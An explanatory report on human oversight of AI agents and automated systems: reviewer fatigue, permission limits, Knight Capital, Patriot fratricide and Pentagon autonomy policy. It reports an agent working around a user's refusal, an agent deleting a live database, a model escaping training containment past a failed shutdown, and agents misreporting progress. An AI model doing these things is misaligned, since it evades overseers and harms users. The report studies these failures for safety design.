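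Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to the code did look more closely at several kinds of action, including destructive commands. These findings all come from volunteers describing their own habits.

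Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. Most said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so their inattention is at least partly selective.

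Such inattention is easy to understand. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. She will see a dangerous prompt about once every 100 working days, and reading every prompt for 20 seconds would take her about 55 hours over that period. The time would be well spent if it stopped a command that would have destroyed her company's database, but few people can keep reading carefully through thousands of harmless prompts.

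Even careful reading may not be enough, because an approval prompt shows a command but not its effects. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and judged that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not given enough information to judge by. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports can't show how often review fails, because people rarely report prompts that worked.

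Refusing doesn't always restore control either. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who turned down several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued the work in another way. Agents often do this by design, and it is useful when a safer method exists. But the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method complied with the refusal. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

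### Colonoscopies without the software

There is less evidence for Bainbridge's other worry, the loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured whether doctors who have got used to AI do worse without it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. All 19 endoscopists were experienced.

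Before the software arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 unassisted procedures (28.4%). After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unassisted procedures (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The procedures were not randomized, so a different mix of patients or the time of year could explain part of the drop. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose knowledge, so if the effect is real, it may have more to do with habits of looking, which might return with practice. A drop in unaided performance matters for oversight because a doctor who sees less without the software is less likely to notice what the software has missed. The study did not test this directly, and it does not show that patients did worse overall, since doctors using the software may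 have found more.

### Redesigning the overseer's job

Mitchell and colleagues accept most of this evidence and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that the problem could get worse if developers train models on users' approvals and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly. Training would then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make it harder for the next user to notice a problem.

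They conclude that developers and employers should redesign oversight around what people can actually do, rather than give up on it. They want software to interrupt at the points that matter and employers to protect workers' attention and skill. They propose many remedies, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

Automated checks before human review have the strongest evidence, since Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the planted commands than people did. Limits on what an agent may do without approval have a mixed record. When Yan's participants wrote their own limits, they mostly left the decisions for later. An organisation can avoid that problem by setting limits that software enforces, but someone has to be willing to forbid some actions outright.

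Mitchell and colleagues also recommend letting an agent finish a unit of work and then reviewing all its changes at once. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that allows this by holding back every change until the user accepts it. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer interactions with the user and matched the usual success rate of 99%. These results show that the design gives people a real chance to refuse changes, but the tests didn't measure how often a tired person would do so. YoloFS also covers only files on the user's machine, so it would not have saved Grigorev's cloud database.

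Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output to check whether the reviewer is still paying attention. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large trial of this as a way to measure attention, and the planted commands exposed lapses that an approval rate alone could not. The experiment did not test whether regular planted errors would keep reviewers alert, though they might if reviewers came to expect them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

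The proposal to make reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the machine's comes from research on AI advice, where such measures have reduced over-reliance. But Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users tend to dislike systems designed this way, so companies competing for customers have a reason to leave these measures out. Two other proposals are new and still need testing. One would track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, and the other would track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires.

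Mitchell and colleagues expect some critics to argue that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that agents act instead of returning results for a person to evaluate, and may improve faster than their users can adjust. The drop in refusals within a single session suggests that experience alone won't fix the problem, since people got worse at approving with practice.

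The recommendations for breaks, shifts, task rotation and regular practice without AI come mostly from research on other kinds of automation, as does the rule that approvers should not benefit from the approval. They are plausible for AI agents, and several don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired. But they take up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save. A team that spends one day in ten working without its agents gives up about a tenth of the benefit to keep the skills it needs to supervise them. Few employers will accept that without better evidence that it works.

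## How do companies limit what systems may do alone?

Companies try to decide in advance what a system may do alone, how much it may spend or change, and what will make it stop. They do this because human reviewers miss more as they tire, while limits enforced by software work equally well all day. Most of these limits fall into six kinds, and they work best in combination.

### Six kinds of limit

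The most basic limit is a list of the commands a system may run, the files it may open and the accounts it may use. An agent that answers customers' questions needs to read their orders but doesn't need to change them. Tomašev and colleagues would go further and allow read-only access to particular rows of a database. If an agent passes part of its work to another agent, they want it to pass on only the permissions that part needs, so that a fault in the second agent can't spread. Lists are weakest where permitted actions can be combined. For example, a company that lets an agent read customer records and send email has in effect let it email those records to strangers.

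A spending cap limits how much a system can spend rather than which types of action it can take. The retailer that lets its system refund up to $50 without asking has limited the size of each refund but not the total, which could reach $2 million a year for 40,000 refunds. The system issues about 110 refunds on an average day, worth at most $5,500, so a daily cap of $10,000 would rarely interfere with ordinary business and would stop a runaway system on the first day. The cap has to cover all copies of the system together, since ten agents with $10,000 each can spend $100,000. Companies can also cap time and computing power. Mittal and colleagues found that one of the failures users met most often was an agent that kept running without making progress, and that researchers had studied this failure least.

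Companies also require systems to take reversible steps first. An agent drafts an email before sending it and copies a table before changing it. If the last step is a deletion, the company can delay it, for instance by hiding the records for a week before erasing them. Anyone who notices they are gone during that week can get them back in minutes. The delay does little to protect records that people consult once a year.

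In a gradual rollout, a company gives a new system to a few users, or assigns it a small share of the work, before releasing it fully. If only 1% of customers get a faulty version, the damage builds up about a hundredth as fast as in a full release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks exposed new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. Such a trial is informative only if the small group meets the same conditions as the large one.

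Under escalation, the system settles routine cases and passes unusual ones to a person, who sees far fewer requests than someone approving every action. A company can fix the triggers in advance, such as any payment above $500 or any change to live data. It can also let the system ask for help when it recognises that it is unsure. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own usage records, found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. An agent that is confident but wrong won't ask, so a company needs fixed triggers as well.

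An automatic stop, or circuit breaker, cuts a system off as soon as a measured quantity passes a threshold, without waiting for human approval. The measurement and the switch should be outside the system they control, because a program that has gone wrong may also misreport what it is doing. The company also has to decide how the system should stop, because an agent that halts halfway through moving a database can leave the database in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

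### A bound on the loss

A simple sum shows what each of these limits contributes. Let r be the fastest rate at which a faulty system can do damage. Let T be the time from its first harmful action until it stops, which is the time to detect the fault plus the time to act on it. Let U be the harm that doesn't depend on how long the system runs, such as the effect of a single action that nobody can undo. The loss L is then limited by

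L ≤ r × T + U

Spending caps and gradual rollout mainly reduce r. Monitoring and automatic stops shorten T. Taking reversible steps first and requiring a person's approval for irreversible ones both reduce U. Narrow permissions can reduce both r and U.

Suppose the refund system can pay out 20 refunds of $50 a minute, or $1,000. A fault that starts at midnight and goes unnoticed until 8 a.m. could cost $480,000. An alarm that stops the system within ten minutes would limit the loss to $10,000, as would the daily cap. The company has good reason to use both, since either would still limit the loss if the other failed.

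The bound is only as reliable as the figure for r. A company that uses the system's normal rate will underestimate the loss, because a faulty program may run much faster.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the incident in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

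Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Before the New York Stock Exchange opened a new trading scheme, Knight meant to replace old code in this program that it had not used since 2003. A technician copied the new version to seven servers and missed the eighth. When the scheme opened, orders for it carried a marker that activated the old code on that server. The old code should have stopped once it had traded the number of shares the customer wanted, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted them without retesting the old code.

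The server therefore kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute. If it had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million and saved about $410 million. When losses grow that fast, an automatic stop is worth having even if it is oversensitive. Even if each unnecessary halt cost $100,000 in missed business, stopping a real fault one minute sooner would save enough to cover a hundred of them.

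Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not linked it to an automatic control that could have stopped the trading. The positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, so they would have passed the limit in about a second. Senior staff noticed the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

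From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, a system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the order program and identified an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempt to shorten T, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, but this increased r because those servers then started running the old code too. It is safer to stop a system before looking for the cause, provided that stopping it does no harm itself.

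Knight installed the new code gradually, on a few servers at a time from 27 July. The scheme that used the code didn't open until 1 August, so the early installations presumably couldn't have revealed the problem.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, before they reach the market. Brokers must also describe the controls in writing and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

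Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Ten months before the disaster, another of Knight's systems had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't broadly review whether its other controls could stop erroneous orders.

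Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). That was less than 3% of what the fault had already cost. The risk of such a loss was a far stronger reason to fit an automatic stop than the threat of a fine, yet Knight had not fitted one.

### How far people let agents run

An Anthropic study published in February 2026 gives some idea of how much people let coding agents do without approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. The typical turn lasted 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25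 minutes to over 45.

So experienced users seem to accept that mistakes may continue longer before anyone stops them, and to count on noticing the serious ones. Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring and argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, although its later experiment with planted commands supports part of it. The February figures also predate auto mode, which Anthropic was extending to most of its Claude apps by late October.

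The study also covered 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. If that figure is right, checking irreversible actions separately would take little work, because a person would look at only eight actions in every thousand, though that is still about 8,000 in the sample.

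Some human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Claude made these classifications by looking at actions one at a time, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true level of involvement is probably lower. Some of the actions may also have been tests with no real consequences.

In a separate study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's analysis tool to sort 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 by how consequential their tasks were. They counted a task as consequential if it affected outsiders, was difficult to undo or could cause serious damage inside an organisation. About 37% of all conversations involved consequential or high-stakes tasks, and another 34% contained no task to assess. Among the conversations that could be assessed,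 the share was 56%, with 44% consequential and 12% high-stakes. When Anthropic (2026) announced the results, it wrote that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, which is true only of the conversations that could be assessed.

These conversations also came from Anthropic's chat service, not its agents. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a contract still has to sign and send it, so much of this is closer to taking advice than to delegating. People were more careful when more was at stake. They used the answer unchanged in 13% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 21% of those about the most trivial tasks, and the average length was 12.4 turns compared with 6.5. The percentages are rough, because an AI model assigned the categories and the researchers had refined each category on just ten sample conversations. Still, people evidently bring serious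 matters to AI quite readily, and an agent can take the last step for them unless somebody sets a limit.

### One deleted database, limit by limit

Alexey Grigorev lost his course platform when he asked Claude Code to clear up duplicate systems and it destroyed the live ones. His account is detailed enough for readers to match each failure to a limit that could have prevented it.

| What happened | Missing limit |
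|---|---|
| The agent had the power to delete the live platform | Permitted actions: a login that can delete only the duplicates |
| It loaded an older file listing the live platform, and Grigorev didn't notice | Escalation: a question to the user whenever the list of managed systems changes |
| One command removed the database, the servers and the network | A cap on how many systems one command may delete |
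| The automatic backups disappeared with the database | Reversible steps first: a backup that the agent can't reach, tested before any deletion |
| The command removed everything in one go | Gradual rollout: deleting one duplicate and checking the result |
| Nothing intervened when the deletion reached a live database | Automatic stop: a lock on any database in use |

A faster alarm would have made little difference, because a single command did the damage. In the PocketOS case the deletion took nine seconds, hardly enough time to read an alert. Almost all the potential loss in these cases was in U, the part that doesn't depend on running time, whereas Knight's loss grew for as long as its program ran. A company that gives an agent access to live data should therefore start with narrow permissions and separate backups. Monitoring is useful mainly for other kinds of failure.

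Grigorev's loss was temporary only because Amazon had a snapshot he didn't know about. Most of the missing limits would have caused him little inconvenience. A deletion lock on a live database, for example, slightly delays its owner on the rare day when he wants to delete it.

### Matching autonomy to the task

Few companies could work out separate limits for every task, so they need a rule for deciding how much freedom each task allows. The framework that Tomašev and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind relies largely on a task's criticality, reversibility, and verifiability (how easily someone can check the result). Code with good tests is much easier to check than open-ended research.

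An agent can have standing permission for tasks that have low criticality and are easy to reverse. In fields such as health care, it would get access only for the duration of one task, and in some cases a person would have to approve that access first. When a result would be too hard to check, Tomašev and colleagues would split the task into pieces small enough to verify before delegating it. If a reversible task goes wrong, the system may give it to another agent, but after a failure in a critical task with irreversible effects, the system must stop or call a person.

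Under this approach, an agent could tidy a company's internal notes on its own. It could also write code for a payment system, as long as tests checked the code and the company could quickly withdraw a faulty version. It should not decide alone which patients to call in for urgent scans, because a missed cancer may be fatal and might not be discovered for months.

The ratings have to reflect what an agent can do as well as what someone has asked it to do. Grigorev would probably have rated removing some duplicates as a minor task. That would have been accurate for the task he had in mind, but his agent had enough access to do something much worse.

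Tomašev and colleagues also propose letting an agent's authority grow with its record. An agent that has earned little trust would have caps on its transactions and mandatory oversight, while one with a good reputation would work with minimal intervention. An agent would lose access immediately if its reputation dropped suddenly or it behaved suspiciously. Because an agent could build up a good record by accepting only easy tasks, they suggest recording which skills it has demonstrated instead of giving it a single score.

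The SEC's market access rule is blunter. Every broker with direct access must set its own limit on total exposure and have a control that enforces it before orders go out. A good record doesn't exempt anyone, which seems wise given what happened at Knight, whose order program generally handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares. Under a reputation system, a program that had worked at that scale for years would presumably have had very wide authority on the morning it failed.

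Brokers can apply the rule by adding up their exposure in dollars and comparing the total with a cap, but most companies have no common unit for harms as different as a deleted medical record and an insulting email. DeepMind's three characteristics apply to both harms. A company could use them to decide how much discretion to give an agent, and also set some overall limits that a good reputation can't raise.

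The rule is also binding, while DeepMind's framework is a proposal. But even a legal duty to certify the controls can become a formality. Knight's chief executive didn't notice a drafting error in the certificate he signed, so he certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying with the rule.

### OpenAI's failed shutdown

In August 2026, OpenAI set deadlines for halting its models during training and testing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring tools designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they had to pause the run immediately. Knight's engineers, by contrast, kept their program running while they tried to understand it.

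On 20 September, a research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside service. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept working for roughly another two and a half hours until a person ended the run manually. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the shutdown had worked, which is a risk with any automatic shutdown that doesn't confirm whether the system has stopped.

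OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and also stopped running them with tools. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI now trains its models without a live internet connection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

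The 35 seconds cover only the last part of T. If detection again took 15 minutes and a person needed three more to give the order, the model would run for nearly 19 minutes, about a ninth as long as in September. Any large further improvement would require faster detection or stopping without an order. The 35-second figure also comes from OpenAI itself. The shutdown that failed in September presumably also seemed adequate beforehand, so regular drills on real runs would be better evidence than a stated time.

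OpenAI's halt system depends less on rating tasks than DeepMind's framework does. It can stop a model during any task, which is useful when staff have misjudged how dangerous the task is. This suits training, where a halt mostly means lost time and money. In a hospital or a power grid, stopping a system can cause harm, so an operator also needs a safe way to carry on without it.

A company that no longer trusts its other limits can also pause the whole programme. OpenAI did this and gave up about eleven days of work on its most capable models, which suggests that it will accept some delay for safety. But OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume.

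### Where limits fail

An automatic stop catches only harm that happens fast enough to cross its threshold. Suppose an agent corrupts one customer record in 10,000 every day. No daily alarm would go off, but after a year the agent would have damaged about 3.6% of the records. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, it could have reversed all the damage in the first month, but by the end of the year even its oldest backup would contain most of the errors. The longer a slow failure goes undetected, the more of its damage becomes permanent.

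Hidden harm causes a similar problem because T starts with the first harmful action, not the first alarm. Mittal and colleagues list agents misrepresenting what they have done among the failures they catalogued, so a company can't rely on an agent's own progress report to trigger a stop. An independent count is a better trigger. The SEC pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its program with those that entered it. Someone would surely have noticed 212 orders turning into millions. Experience may also help people notice failures. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, participants who had never encountered a particular failure rated it as harder to notice than those who had.

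Some actions do all their irreversible harm at once, so even stopping the system immediately afterwards is too late. If an agent emails confidential records to the wrong person, the recipient still has them after the agent deletes its copy. A company can forbid such actions or require a person to approve them, and it can insure against some of the cost, but monitoring won't reduce the loss from the first such action.

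Limits on individual systems can also fail when many systems interact. Suppose 100 firms each let a trading agent sell up to $50 million of shares a day. If the agents run on the same AI model and react to news in the same way, they could sell $5 billion within minutes without any of them exceeding its limit. Knight's program moved prices substantially on its own. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while the program accounted for more than half of the trading, and some other traders got worse prices as a result.

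Tomašev and colleagues expect similar trouble among AI agents that pass tasks to one another. A single failure could set off a series of reassignments that overwhelms the other agents. The company that started the work may be able to monitor only the agent it hired, not the ones that agent hired in turn. The researchers suggest waiting periods before a task can be reassigned again, and higher fees for passing it on repeatedly.

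Automatic stops can make such a failure worse, because a halted system no longer does work that other systems depend on. Each company sees only its own agents, so it can't calculate how fast the whole group could do damage. Limits on the group would have to come from an exchange, a regulator or some other body that can see what all the firms are doing.

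## How do armed forces delegate the use of force?

Armed forces let machines make some firing decisions because people can't always decide fast enough. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracks objects by radar and classifies them by how they move. It can recommend that its crew fire or, in automatic mode, fire by itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

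The first was a British Tornado bomber on its way back to Kuwait on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The classification rules were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been tailored to the threat from Iraq. The system's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The aircraft hadn't answered an electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew had limited information about what else was flying nearby because their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats, not false alarms.

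On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the incident in his 2018 book Army of None. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so the launchers could not fire. When a missile seemed to appear on the screens, an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired at once.

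Nobody decided to fire at the F/A-18. A person did approve the shot at the Tornado, but this didn't prevent the mistake because nearly everything the firing crew knew about the aircraft came from the system that had misclassified it.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so few missiles among so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If it mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and recognised all nine real missiles, about four of its 13 warnings would be about friendly aircraft. This is only an illustration, because not every flight passed near a battery. The board found that crews had learned to trust the Patriot's largely automatic software, which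 suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended better identification of aircraft and better links between air-defence units.

### Three categories of weapon

The US Department of Defense has had a general policy on weapons with autonomous functions, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts these weapons by which decisions the operator makes.

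| Category | What the operator does | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual targets or specific group of targets | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Activates the weapon, which selects targets, and can stop it | On the loop |
| Autonomous without supervision | Activates the weapon, which selects and attacks targets | Out of the loop |

Supervised weapons are formally a kind of autonomous weapon. A Patriot in automatic mode is supervised because its crew can intervene, but the crew whose Patriot shot down an F/A-18 had no time to do so.

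Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a particular model of tank does not. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if its operator sends it at a tank column she has identified, and autonomous if she sends it to find and destroy any tank of a certain model.

The same missile could belong to either category, depending partly on how people intend to use it and not just on what it can do. Some "fire and forget" missiles look for their target only after launch, but they count as semi-autonomous under the directive if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon has become a serious gap as the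 Pentagon adds AI to its weapons, and calls for updated definitions.

### Judgement about the weapon, not each target

Designers of weapons in every category must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that this means judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then choose its own targets. The requirement does not mean, as many readers assume, that a person must approve each target.

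Suppose a commander sends drones over a ten-kilometre square for two hours to destroy one model of enemy tank. She has approved the area, the time and the type of target, but she will not see any particular tank before a drone attacks it. Like the manager who approves a rule for refunds, she has approved a policy. She has to judge whether friendly units or civilian vehicles might enter the square and how often the drones mistake them for tanks. Similarly, commanders could have considered how many friendly aircraft would fly past the Patriot batteries for each real missile before anyone had only a minute to decide.

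The United States has defended the flexibility of the word "appropriate". In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the government argued that the right level of judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. This is reasonable, since a ship under attack from dozens of missiles can't wait for a person to approve each shot. But the word sets no minimum, so two officers could both read the policy correctly and still disagree about whether a weapon allows enough judgement.

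Officials have sometimes described Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, quotes a defence official who said the department ensures that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and attributed this position to the directive. That may describe current practice, but the directive does not require a human in the loop and sets out how the department can approve weapons that work without one.

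### Testing and senior review

All weapons the directive covers must go through realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts to them. They must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must break it off or ask the operator for further input. If the software changes after the main operational tests, testers must check that the safety features still work. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves unexpectedly.

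The directive sets a goal of reducing the chance and consequences of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no figure like aviation's one in a billion. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. According to the directive, this doesn't mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. A Patriot that never fired would avoid hitting friendly aircraft but would also let every enemy missile through. The tolerable rate of false alarms therefore depends on how many real attacks a commander expects. A rate that is acceptable under heavy missile fire may be far too high when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

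Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior US officials before formal development and again before the military starts using them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Before development, they check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that there is a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. Before use, they check the test results, the operators' training and the arrangements for monitoring. If a developer substantially changes the algorithms, targets or intended operating environment, the weapon needs a new review.

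Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming

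A Patriot defending a base against missiles seems to fall into the second group, so the senior review would not have covered the kind of system that killed the three airmen. The directive's testing and training rules would have. The exemption makes sense because these weapons have to react quickly and usually aim at incoming missiles or drones. But the Patriot incidents show that a defensive weapon can kill people when it mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

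The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the testing, in cases of "urgent military need". According to the Congressional Research Service, a law now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver. Another law requires the Pentagon to report every year until 2029 on its approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons.

The directive does not ban any of these weapons, though Lawfare, a national security publication, describes a widespread belief, even inside the department, that it does. As of 2019, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through the senior review, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the reviewers would turn one down.

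A person who approves each target may still rely almost entirely on a machine. The directive applies only to weapons, so it largely does not cover an AI model that suggests targets to officers. NOTUS reports that Claude helped with 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many officers can work at the same time. Early in the war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS does not report that an AI model chose the school, but a person who approves a target from an outdated database is in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

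### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies.

The administration justifies speed by arguing that earlier governments slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while rivals developed autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. It argues that if American forces get good systems late, they lose both their technical lead and the precision that could spare civilians. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, calls for rigorous testing, and keeps commanders accountable. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but doesn't specify which of the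 directive's checks, if any, are unnecessary.

A week later Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He worried that shorter testing or weaker human judgement would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Such incidents could also lead allies to close their bases or airspace to American forces, so an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily introduced weapon into causing one. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent this, whether allies knew about autonomous weapons in their territory, and who would be responsible for limiting harm to civilians, and he also asked about AI systems that recommend targets. He requested answers by 26 June but had heard nothing when NOTUS interviewed him. He told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill also makes it easier to go to war.

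Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the text was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. Soldiers have a strong interest in weapons that don't hit their own side, but they had the same interest in 2003, when the Patriot's designers and commanders failed to prepare it for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

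The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive appeared to be public by early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or changed the policy without publishing it. The law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so some members of Congress may know whether the policy has changed.

Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, covers an October report by a congressional watchdog on Pentagon weapons and projects that use AI. Officials admitted that the weapons and projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programmes. According to an internal memo described by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo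 sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the command should start operating by 1 October 2027 and rapidly build large numbers of inexpensive unmanned systems. Approving every target becomes less practical as each operator controls more drones.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether the maker of an AI model may limit how the armed forces use it. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes how the relationship with Anthropic then broke down. Anthropic reportedly asked how the military was using Claude, and officials worried that the company might try to restrict uses it disliked. The officials wanted AI companies to allow their models to be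 used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but argued that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to run them. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model in such weapons, so the dispute was over permission for future use.

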